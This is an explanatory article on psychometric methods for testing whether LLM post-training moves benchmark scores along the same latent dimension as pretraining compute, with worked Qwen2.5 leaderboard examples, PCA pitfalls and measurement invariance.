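# Whether post-training moves a different latent dimension than pretraining compute

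## Base models, post-trained models and the factors behind benchmark scores

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. All later training is post-training, which turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number per model captures much of the pattern in the scores, similar to the general factor psychologists use to summarise a person's results on many mental tests. More pretraining raises that number. It is less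 clear whether post-training also raises it or changes something different, such as a readiness to follow instructions, that averaging the benchmarks hides.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that a developer spends on pretraining. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use the customary estimate

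C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes to about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Researchers usually put compute on a log scale, because each multiplication of compute by the same factor tends to bring a similar step in performance. Some studies use parameter count instead, which is easier to find out. The two can part company. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, recounts the comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of its size that had more training text for the same compute. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

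Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. The model still predicts the next word, but now trains on prompts paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents one open training recipe, describes the aim as teaching the model to follow instructions and to generate well-formatted responses. Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks, including meeting any explicit constraints on the output. Format compliance is a separate, narrower skill, which means giving an answer in the form that the scoring program can read.

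Preference training typically comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy.

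Another kind of post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced it as a final stage under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program replaces the reward model. For example, it compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known answer and gives a reward if they match.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives a common description of the two stages, in which pretraining supplies broad linguistic competence and world knowledge, and post-training adapts the model to follow instructions, specialise and behave helpfully. This division may not be strict, because *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) lists mathematics and tool use among the objectives of the reinforcement learning stage, and those look more like abilities than ways of behaving. A strict division would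 determine in advance which latent dimensions post-training can move.

Early post-training took little compute. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) Even so, human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Newer recipes use more compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the generation of synthetic training data for Olmo 3, an open model family, at about 4.9 million GPU-hours. From here on, C counts only pretraining compute, and any compute used afterwards counts as part of post-training.

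Olmo 3 also allows a clean comparison because its Instruct and Think versions share the same pretraining. At each of two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters), its developers fine-tuned one pretrained model on worked reasoning, then trained both versions from the result. The Instruct version received instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, while the Think version received its own DPO and reinforcement learning. Any difference between the two versions at a given size must therefore come from post-training. A paired comparison between a base model and a post-trained model made from it works the same way.

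### Six benchmarks

Most of the evidence uses version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched in June 2024. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, when its creators judged that the benchmarks no longer covered newer models' reasoning and agentic abilities. By then it held results for 4,576 open models, with from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The leaderboard ran the same public code on all of them, which makes the results unusually well suited to statistical analysis. But the entries are not independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a small number of base models.

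A benchmark battery is a set of benchmarks that an analyst studies together, and this one has six. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, IFEval, which has 541 prompts containing 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as using no commas, writing more than 400 words, or putting the entire output in JSON. A response can pass even if its content is wrong. The leaderboard applies the strict version of the check, both to whole prompts and to single instructions.

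*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The leaderboard uses only the level 5 problems. The model has to write out a solution and put its final answer in a box, and a program compares that answer with the correct one.

The other four benchmarks are multiple-choice. GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the field score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts with half an hour and full web access score 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made MMLU harder by removing easy and faulty questions, adding others that require more reasoning, and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. The result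 has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) collects 23 tasks, ranging from parsing logical expressions to detecting sarcasm, on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the tasks were selected. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduced 756 problems generated from stories hundreds of words long, in which the reader must identify a murderer, work out where a character believes an object is, or assign people to jobs.

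Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* gives the settings:

| Benchmark | Worked examples in the prompt | Form of the answer | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0 | free text, checked by program | 0% |
| MATH Level 5 | 4 | free text, exact match on the final answer | 0% |
| BBH | 3 | choice among 2 to 19 options | 5% to 50%, depending on the task |
| GPQA | 0 | choice among 4 | 25% |
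| MuSR | 0 | choice among 2, 5 or 3, depending on the task | 50%, 20% or 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | choice among up to 10 | 10% |

Kearns explains that on BBH, the program takes the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model always gives an answer. On IFEval and MATH, the model has to write a response, and it can lose the point if the response is poorly formatted.

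The leaderboard puts the six benchmarks on one scale, where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the rescaled score as 100 × (r − c)/(1 − c), where r is the raw proportion correct and c is the guessing rate, or as zero if r is below c. A raw 60% on GPQA becomes 46.7. A model's overall score is the plain average of its six rescaled scores.

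### Why scores move together, and how to model it

Benchmark scores could rise and fall together across models for several reasons. One is scale. A developer who spends ten times as much on pretraining gets a model that is better at nearly everything, so scores will correlate positively in any collection of small and large models. The benchmarks also draw on common skills, since all of them require the model to read a question and most require some inference. They share testing conditions too, so a model that handles the prompt format badly may lose points on several benchmarks at once. Hardy and colleagues warn that one total score can mix general capability, peculiarities of single benchmarks and artefacts of evaluation in unknown proportions.

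The factor model, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives this a precise form. It treats a model's scores as the product of a few latent dimensions, unobserved quantities that the analyst infers from the way scores vary together:

x = Λz + e.

Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores (measured from their averages), z is the model's position on the latent dimensions, and Λ is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each benchmark's score reflects each dimension. The term e covers noise and anything peculiar to one benchmark. The analyst observes only x, and so first finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, then uses them to estimate each model's z from its scores. These estimates are called factor scores.

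Suppose there is only one latent dimension, with loadings of 0.9 on BBH and 0.7 on MATH. With all quantities standardised, the model implies a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 between the two benchmarks. If the products of the loadings match the observed correlations for every pair of benchmarks, one dimension is enough to account for them. A latent dimension with positive loadings on all or nearly all the benchmarks is called a general factor (g). The term describes a pattern of correlations but doesn't explain it. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size, which is a developer's design choice rather than a capability.

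Hardy and colleagues use a richer version, fitted to individual questions instead of benchmark totals. Each question loads on g and on one specific factor, which represents what the questions of one benchmark share after the general factor has been removed. If instruction following appears only in IFEval, an analysis of six benchmark totals cannot distinguish it from noise. The ability is then absorbed into e, and the latent space contains no dimension for post-training to move. When the analysis uses individual questions, the same ability can appear as IFEval's specific factor.

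Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis. PCA finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component (PC1), and then does the same for the remaining variation. PC1 often serves as a stand-in for the general factor, and in Ruan and colleagues' work it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. Kearns shows that PCA amounts to a factor model with the error term e set to zero, so it treats all variation as shared across benchmarks. A quirk of one benchmark's prompt or answer format therefore ends up in the components, whereas a factor model can leave it in e. This is a reason to prefer factor analysis for studying post-training, which changes how models handle formats. Neither method can distinguish a quirk that several benchmarks share from a latent dimension.

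A further difficulty is that, with more than one dimension, the scores do not determine a unique set of axes. For any invertible matrix R, Λz = (ΛR)(R⁻¹z), so the analyst can rotate or stretch the axes, adjust the loadings to match, and obtain exactly the same fit to the data. PCA fixes the axes by a rule about variance, while factor analysts often choose a rotation that gives each benchmark a large loading on few dimensions because the result is easier to name. Labels such as "reasoning" or "instruction following" therefore depend partly on the analyst's choice of axes.

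If two changes in z point in the same direction, they still do under any choice of axes, because the same matrix transforms both. Stretching an axis, however, can create or remove a right angle between two changes. The data can therefore provide evidence on whether post-training moves models in the same direction as compute without any agreement about axes, but the claim that post-training moves an independent dimension needs the axes stated.

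### Four possible answers

Write z(C, T) for the latent position of a model with pretraining compute C and post-training T, with T = 0 for a base model. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, Ruan and colleagues take position to be linear in the logarithm of compute:

z(C, 0) = ν + θ log C.

The vector θ is the direction in which compute moves a model family, and ν is the family's starting point. The main analysis covers only base models, to avoid the complications of instruction tuning. Post-training adds a displacement d = z(C, T) − z(C, 0), and the question is how d relates to θ.

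It may be that d = aθ for some positive number a. Post-training would then have the same effect as extra pretraining, and its size could be expressed as a multiple of compute (with logs to base ten, a factor of 10ᵃ). When a base model is compared with its post-trained version, the gains across benchmarks should be in the same proportions as the gains from a bigger base model. In an invented example, ten times the compute adds 12 points on MMLU-Pro, 9 on BBH and 3 on IFEval. A post-trained model in that family that gained 30 points on IFEval should also gain 120 on MMLU-Pro, which is impossible. The proportions change near the floor and ceiling of a test, but a large jump on one benchmark with the others flat would still rule out this hypothesis. Where the hypothesis holds, a leaderboard gain from post-training deserves the same trust as one from pretraining, and should carry over to tests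 outside the battery.

Alternatively, d may point along a different dimension and leave g unchanged. The obvious candidate is instruction following. A base model and its post-trained version would then differ sharply on IFEval but hardly at all on GPQA or BBH. That would be a real and useful improvement, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model can solve harder problems.

A mixture is also possible: d = aθ + u, where u lies off the line that compute follows. Here a need not be positive, so post-training could raise instruction following while lowering general ability. The pair's profile of gains would look like that of a larger base model with something added or taken away on particular benchmarks. The data determine d and θ, but the split between aθ and u depends on the choice of axes, which is a matter of convention. The claim that a third of a gain is general therefore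 has no meaning until someone specifies what counts as having no general part, for instance a zero score on g.

The last possibility is that post-training leaves z unchanged and changes only how z converts into scores. In the notation above, it would alter Λ, or add a constant to some benchmarks, while leaving d = 0. A base model might know the answer to a competition problem but keep writing past it or fail to put it in the required box, so its score would understate its ability. Training that fixes this is called elicitation because it makes the model show an ability it already has. If this explanation is right, gains should be largest where the model must write its answer in a set form, and they should shrink when testers supply more worked examples or read the answer off the option probabilities.

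The second and fourth accounts are hard to separate. Format compliance can raise scores on both IFEval and MATH, and a factor analysis will then show a latent dimension that the two benchmarks share. Format compliance is the ability IFEval is meant to test, but it distorts MATH scores as a measure of mathematical ability. The statistics are the same under either account, so only a change in the scoring can separate them.

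A large gain on one benchmark can change a model's leaderboard rank. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that launched version 2, acknowledges that the format of IFEval tends to favour chat and instruction-tuned models. IFEval makes up a sixth of the leaderboard average, so a model that gains 60 points on it and nothing elsewhere gains 10 points overall. At launch, the first-ranked model (43.02) led the second (36.67) by only 6.35 points.

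The second model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is a good test case for the four answers. Its rescaled GPQA score was 4.92, compared with 19.67 for the base model. In raw terms, accuracy fell from about 40% to about 29%, close to guessing. Hugging Face wondered whether heavy instruction tuning had damaged expert knowledge. Yet when Wang and colleagues tested the same pair on MMLU-Pro, the overall score rose from 52.8% to 56.2%, with engineering up by more than eight points and physics almost unchanged (49.8% and 49.6%). They gave the models five worked examples and had them write out their reasoning before answering, whereas the GPQA prompt had no examples. If post-training had wiped out much of the model's science knowledge, its physics score should have fallen on MMLU-Pro too, unless the written reasoning made up for the loss. A change in how the model turns knowledge into a choice among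 four letters seems the likelier explanation, but the comparison cannot prove it because both the tests and the procedures differed.

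## How to tell which dimension a training change has moved

An analyst can check in five steps whether post-training has moved a model in the same direction as extra pretraining compute:

1. Take a paired comparison and run both models on the same benchmarks, with the same prompts and scoring code.
2. Subtract the base model's scores from the post-trained model's. This gives the change vector Δ, with one entry per benchmark.
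3. Take several base models of the same family that differ in pretraining compute and, for each benchmark, fit a straight line of score against log C. The slopes make up the compute direction b.
4. Project Δ on b. The coefficient a = (Δ·b)/(b·b) is the amount of extra compute that comes closest to reproducing the change. (The dot means: multiply the two vectors benchmark by benchmark and add up.)
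5. Subtract that part and look at the remainder, u = Δ − ab, one benchmark at a time.

In the notation of the factor model, Δ is Λd plus noise and b is Λθ, so if d and θ point the same way, Δ and b do too. The cosine of the angle between Δ and b, (Δ·b)/(|Δ||b|), measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The square of the cosine is the share of the squared length of Δ that lies along b. The third step assumes that straight lines describe a family well. Ruan and colleagues found that straight lines explain more than 90% of the variance in PC1 within each family, but fit the later components less well.

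Psychologists use a closely related procedure, the method of correlated vectors. As *By their words ye shall know them* describes it, the analyst correlates the g loadings of the subtests in an IQ battery with the size of some effect on each subtest. A high correlation suggests that the effect works through general ability. For the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, the correlation was negative.

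### Worked example: Qwen2.5

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give leaderboard scores for base models and average scores for the instruct models made from each, leaving out models specialised in mathematics. All scores are raw proportions correct. A small example can use two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, with parameter count as a proxy for pretraining compute. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters doubles compute only if both models were trained on the same amount of text.

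| | BBH | IFEval | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 14B base | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 14B instruct (average) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Change with size, b | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Change with post-training, Δ | +0.03 | +0.46 | +0.26 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
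| Part of Δ along b | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Remainder, u | −0.03 | +0.43 | +0.21 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

The products of the two changes add up to Δ·b = 0.0211, and b·b is 0.0240, so a is 0.88. Along the compute direction, post-training was therefore worth a little less than one doubling in model size. The length of Δ is 0.538 and the length of b is 0.155, so the cosine between them is 0.0211/(0.538 × 0.155), or about 0.25. This means only 6% of the squared length of the post-training change lies along the compute direction.

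Even that 6% depends on two benchmarks. IFEval and MATH contribute 0.0294 to Δ·b, and the other four together contribute −0.0083. The cosine falls to about 0.17 without IFEval and to about −0.58 if MATH is removed too, so on the other four benchmarks post-training moved the model, on balance, against the compute direction. The remainder is positive on the two benchmarks where the model writes out its answer and negative on all four multiple-choice benchmarks.

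One pair is enough to reject the simplest hypothesis, that post-training just has the same effect as extra compute. At 0.03 per doubling of compute, a gain of 0.46 on IFEval would take about fifteen doublings. Those doublings would also raise the MMLU-Pro score by 1.38, but it fell. Rounding or sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

The smaller numbers are much less reliable. On MuSR, the bigger base model leads by 0.01, but a score near 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.018. The compute direction comes from just two models, too few to estimate its error. The instruct row averages many models, some of which may have been trained with quite different recipes.

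The comparison is also biased, because the 14B base model appears in both vectors, with a plus sign in b and a minus sign in Δ. If its GPQA score was high by chance, compute looks more helpful and post-training more harmful than they are, which pushes the cosine down. Using the 7B pair instead reverses the bias, because the 7B base model has a minus sign in both vectors. That pair's change is (−0.02, +0.28, +0.10, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01), and the three cosines are 0.22, 0.12 and −0.81. The order and signs are the same as before, which is somewhat reassuring, but the −0.81 rests on differences of one or two hundredths, so rounding could account for much of it.

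The cosine is a better measure here than the correlation used in the method of correlated vectors. A correlation subtracts each vector's average, so it discards any improvement common to all the benchmarks, which is what a general factor produces. For the 14B pair on all six benchmarks, the cosine is +0.25, whereas the correlation would have been −0.37.

### Units and benchmarks

Cosines other than 1 and −1 depend on the units of the scores, because stretching an axis changes angles. Analysts disagree about which units to use. Ruan and colleagues subtract each benchmark's average but do not rescale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) standardises the scores, dividing by each benchmark's standard deviation across models so that all benchmarks have the same spread. A third option is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where further gains in the raw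 score are harder to make.

The 14B pair gives these cosines in different units. The standard deviations come from the same table by Jin and colleagues, which has twelve rows covering four base models and two post-trained versions of each.

| Scores | All six benchmarks | Without IFEval | Without IFEval and MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.58 |
| Logit | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.59 |
| Standardised on the four base models | −0.20 | −0.39 | −0.74 |
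| Standardised on all twelve rows | −0.51 | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Standardising the scores reverses the sign of the cosine for the full battery. GPQA scores in the table range from 0.30 to 0.40, so a change of 0.08 is more than two standard deviations. IFEval scores range from 0.12 to 0.82, so standardising reduces their weight, and reduces it further when the post-trained models are included in calculating the standard deviation. Raw scores give more weight to the benchmarks that vary most, while standardising shifts weight to those on which models hardly differ, where more of the difference may be noise. For example, if the 14B base model had scored 0.37 on GPQA instead of 0.40, a difference of little more than one standard error, the cosine would have been 0.01 instead of −0.20, using the same standard deviations.

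The right-hand column is negative in every row, so these multiple-choice scores moved against the compute direction regardless of the units. But the choice of units affects whether post-training as a whole appears to have moved "partly along" the compute direction, and a single cosine for the full battery means little unless the analyst states the units and the benchmarks.

The compute direction can also change within a model family. Ruan and colleagues list scores for Qwen1.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Between the 0.5B and 1.8B models, estimated compute rises 3.6-fold, HellaSwag (a test of commonsense reasoning) rises by 0.124 and MMLU by 0.074. Between 14B and 72B, compute rises 3.9-fold, but HellaSwag rises by only 0.049 and MMLU by 0.078. HellaSwag scores are by then above 0.8 and have little room to rise. Converting scores to logits reduces the change in proportions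 but doesn't remove it. Estimating b from base models near the one in the paired comparison is therefore safer than estimating it from the whole family.

The choice of benchmarks determines how much weight each ability gets. Adding five more tests of explicit constraints to the six benchmarks would make the cosine depend more on whatever those tests measure, even if no model changed. A useful check is to recompute the cosine with one benchmark dropped at a time, as with IFEval above, and report the range.

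### Which models set the axes

The projection needs only one model family and one pair of models. Many studies instead run a PCA on a large collection of models and measure how post-trained models score on PC1. Those scores depend on which models are in the collection, because PC1 is the direction in which the sampled models differ most, whatever the cause.

A constructed dataset makes this visible. It has three benchmarks: a multiple-choice test, a test of explicit constraints and a test of written mathematics. Six base models, at compute steps s = 0 to 5, score 20 + 10s, 10 + 3s and 5 + 6s on them. Each step of post-training then takes 2 points from the multiple-choice test and adds 15 on constraints and 8 on mathematics. Suppose contributors fine-tune only the two middle base models (s = 2 and s = 3), and each of these has three fine-tunes, with one, two and three steps of post-training.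 PCA on the raw scores gives:

| Models in the sample | Variance on PC1 | Multiple choice | Constraints | Written maths | Cosine with compute | Cosine with post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models | 100% | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Two base models and their six fine-tunes | 92% | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| All twelve | 71% | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

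With base models only, PC1 is the compute direction. With two base models and their fine-tunes, compute hardly varies and PC1 becomes a post-training axis, even if the scores are standardised (the weights are then −0.27, 0.70 and 0.66). The full set of twelve is the most misleading of the three because all its weights are positive, so PC1 could be mistaken for a general factor, yet it lies much closer to post-training than to compute. An analyst who saw fine-tunes score highly on it might conclude that post-training raises general ability, when the fine-tunes had largely defined the axis.

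Fitting the axes on base models alone avoids that circularity but has its own drawback. On the first row's PC1, one step of post-training counts for about half a step of compute, because the constraint and mathematics tests also have weight on PC1. A model with three steps of post-training would therefore rank above a base model one compute step larger, even though its multiple-choice score had fallen by 6 points. The PC1 score does not show that fall, so the analyst has to examine the remainder as well.

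Running separate PCAs on base and chat models can't show which dimension post-training moved. *Safetywashing* (2024) ran one PCA on 27 base models and another on 26 chat models, and the first component captured 78.3% and 70.8% of the variance, respectively. Ruan and colleagues also ran a separate PCA on instruction-tuned models and found components much like those of base models. These results suggest that each kind of model has a dominant dimension, but each PCA subtracts its own group's average, which removes the average difference between the groups that we need to measure.

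The Open LLM Leaderboard has data that could fill the second and third rows of the table. Jin and colleagues identified the base model for 3,360 of its entries, about three-quarters. Qwen2.5 accounts for 796 entries, including 332 from the 14B model. They ran a separate PCA on the models made from each of eight common base models and compared the spaces spanned by the first three components. For five of the base models, these spaces nearly coincided, with cosine distances of 0.03 or less. The spaces for the other three (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B) were at distances of 0.23 to 0.36 from those five. Pretraining compute is essentially constant within each group, so the components mostly describe differences in what contributors did after pretraining. The agreement among five groups is evidence that post-training has recurring directions, but the other three differ enough that one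 set of axes should not be treated as universal.

Smaller collections are even more sensitive. Krakauer used four benchmarks (MMLU, MATH, a school arithmetic test and a coding test) and found that PC1 explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released later. Four models are too few to establish a change in structure, as Krakauer acknowledges. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows a good way to test for this sensitivity. Its PCA covers 18 models on a mix of safety and capability measures. One safety benchmark, AgentHarm, has a loading of 0.33 on the first component. Removing single models left the direction of the component unchanged in 17 of 18 cases, but removing all of Meta's models changed AgentHarm's loading to −0.10. For leaderboard data, the equivalent test is to remove a base model together with every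 model derived from it, since removing a single fine-tune leaves dozens of near-copies in the data.

### Measurement invariance

Even after the axes are settled, the factor scores of base and post-trained models are comparable only if the same latent position produces the same expected benchmark scores in both groups. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. *Position* (2025) gives the psychometrician William Meredith's formal definition, under which the distribution of scores must not depend on the group once the latent variable is fixed.

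In the factor model, with g standing for the group (base or post-trained), the scores are

x = τ_g + Λ_g z + e.

The new term τ is the list of intercepts, the expected scores of a model at z = 0. Researchers usually test invariance in stages, which *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out for survey data. Configural invariance means that the same benchmarks measure each latent dimension in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so one unit of z has the same effect on scores in both groups. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which are necessary for treating a difference in average scores as a difference in average latent position. Strict invariance, which Wicherts and Dolan (2010) require in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, adds equal residual variances.

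Many researchers test the loadings but not the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan report that only 27 of 110 invariance studies published in psychology journals in 2005 tested the intercepts. To show the consequences, they re-analysed a Dutch intelligence test taken by 196 seven-year-olds from the majority population and 131 of Moroccan and Turkish descent. The loadings were equal in the two groups, and an earlier team had judged the test largely fair. But the minority children scored much lower on vocabulary than expected from their results on related subtests. Three of the twelve subtests had lower intercepts for the minority children, and these differences together lowered the group's average IQ by about 7 points.

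The method that exposed the bias is a version of the projection. If two groups differ only in their position on one latent dimension, the gap between their average scores on each test must be proportional to that test's loading. A gap that is too large for its loading indicates an intercept difference. In the Qwen2.5 example, IFEval and MATH correspond to the vocabulary subtest, except that their intercepts seem to have gone up.

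An ability shift raises every benchmark in proportion to its loading, whereas an intercept shift moves one benchmark by the same amount at every level of ability. Wicherts and Dolan point out that an intercept shift may reflect a real difference in the specific ability a subtest measures, and that it counts as bias only when the aim is to measure something broader. A higher IFEval intercept after post-training may therefore reflect a real gain in instruction following, but it still biases IFEval as an indicator of g.

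Post-training may also change the loadings. For example, a base model might put its final answer in the required box only half the time, and post-training might raise this to 95%. A model that can solve 20% of the problems would then go from 10% to 19% on MATH, and one that can solve 60% would go from 30% to 57%. Neither model's mathematical ability has changed, but the stronger one gains three times as many points because the slope between ability and score is steeper. Subtracting a fixed amount from every post-trained model's score would therefore be the wrong correction.

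### Separating ability from intercepts

An analyst cannot tell from the average scores alone how much of a change came from the latent positions z and how much from the intercepts τ. Raising every latent position by δ raises the average scores by Λδ, and so does raising the intercepts by Λδ. To separate the two, the analyst has to assume that some benchmarks, called anchors, have the same intercepts in both groups.

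For the Qwen2.5 pair, the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the four multiple-choice benchmarks are the anchors, the best fit is that general ability fell slightly, by about 0.43 of a doubling in size, while the intercepts of IFEval and MATH rose by about 0.47 and 0.29. If IFEval and MATH are the anchors instead, ability rose by about 6.5 doublings, and all four multiple-choice intercepts fell steeply, by 0.63 in the case of MMLU-Pro. The second explanation looks far-fetched, but we can't reject it just because it requires four intercepts to shift rather than two. The four benchmarks share a format, so one change in how models handle that format could lower them all. A milder version, in which ability rose a little and multiple-choice scores understate the gain, is quite plausible. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the answer format or the scoring.

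Analysts can also look for anchors among individual questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this for translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using about 100 instruction-tuned models. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They used these to put English and each other language on a common scale, then tested whether each remaining question had become harder or easier in translation. This method does not assume that models are equally able in every language. The same test could compare base models with post-trained ones, but it would fail if post-training shifted the difficulty of all the questions together, because such a shift can leave their rankings unchanged.

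Research on the Flynn effect is the closest precedent for a full model, because it tests whether rising scores mean rising g. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, found that invariance between generations did not hold in their studies of five intelligence tests, and that intercepts shifted in some subtests but not others. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used 11 subtests taken by 1,187 children between 1957 and 1999. Their model lets birth date affect the general factor and, separately, the score on one chosen subtest. Gains were not strictly proportional to g loadings, since scores rose more than the loadings implied on the non-verbal subtests and less on the verbal ones.

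Carried over to language models, with T = 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model, the equations would be

g = β log C + γT + error,

x_j = τ_j + λ_j g + α_j T + error.

Here γ is the shift in general ability, g, and α_j is the direct effect of post-training on benchmark j, apart from any effect through g. Giangrande and colleagues estimate the direct effects for one subtest at a time, because estimating all of them at once would leave γ undetermined. Language models would also require base and post-trained versions at several sizes, and a T × g term for any benchmark whose loading post-training might change. Hardy and colleagues fit a regression of this general kind to leaderboard data, with controls for contributor and model type.

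## What factor scores show about pretraining compute

Post-training can raise general ability only if the general factor measures more than a model's size. Factor scores from large collections of models help test this because they show how closely the general factor follows pretraining compute and how much it varies among models with similar compute.

### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first study of this kind. They used published results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford researchers. The models ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

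The three factors were named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage load highly on comprehension. Language modelling covers tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text, such as tweets. Reasoning covers mathematics and pattern-matching problems, as well as a test of social bias and one of common misconceptions.

Factor scores average zero across the sample, with a standard deviation of about one. Two large InstructGPT models, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, far ahead of the next model at 1.04. On language modelling, the leaders were three base models, GPT-NeoX (1.22), GPT-J (1.11) and BLOOM (1.06), none of which did well on the other two factors. The three smaller InstructGPT models came last there, with text-ada-001 at −4.00. The correlations with model characteristics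 follow the same pattern:

| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of parameter count | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

The sample can't show whether scale raises everything while tuning trades language modelling for reasoning, because it can't separate tuning from size and model family. Only eight of the 29 models had instruction tuning: five from OpenAI, two from Cohere and one from Anthropic. A correlation with tuning therefore also reflects whatever else set those developers' models apart, such as their training data. Controlling for developer would leave very little data, because only OpenAI and Cohere have both tuned and untuned models in the sample. The two models with the highest reasoning scores are also the largest tuned models, so their scores can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size. The correlation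 between tuning and reasoning, recomputed from the published factor scores, is 0.48 (slightly above the reported 0.44), and it drops to 0.21 without those two models.

Comparing models of the same listed size from the same developer removes some of the confounding. These are the differences in factor scores, tuned minus untuned, with the effect of scale among the untuned GPT-3 models in the last row:

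| Comparison | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada, text-ada-001 | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| GPT-3 babbage, text-babbage-001 | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| GPT-3 curie, text-curie-001 | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 davinci, text-davinci-003 | +0.52 | +0.34 | +3.60 |
| Cohere medium, Command (6.1B) | +0.71 | −0.31 | +0.12 |
| Cohere xlarge, Command (52.4B) | +0.42 | −0.44 | +0.51 |
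| *GPT-3 ada, GPT-3 davinci (scale only)* | +2.91 | +0.64 | +0.55 |

Scale mainly raised comprehension and improved the other two factors a little. In five of the six pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was worse at predicting ordinary text, whereas larger models are better at it. This makes sense, since post-training no longer rewards a model for predicting whatever text comes next. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the smallest models may be too small to fine-tune without disrupting what they had learned.

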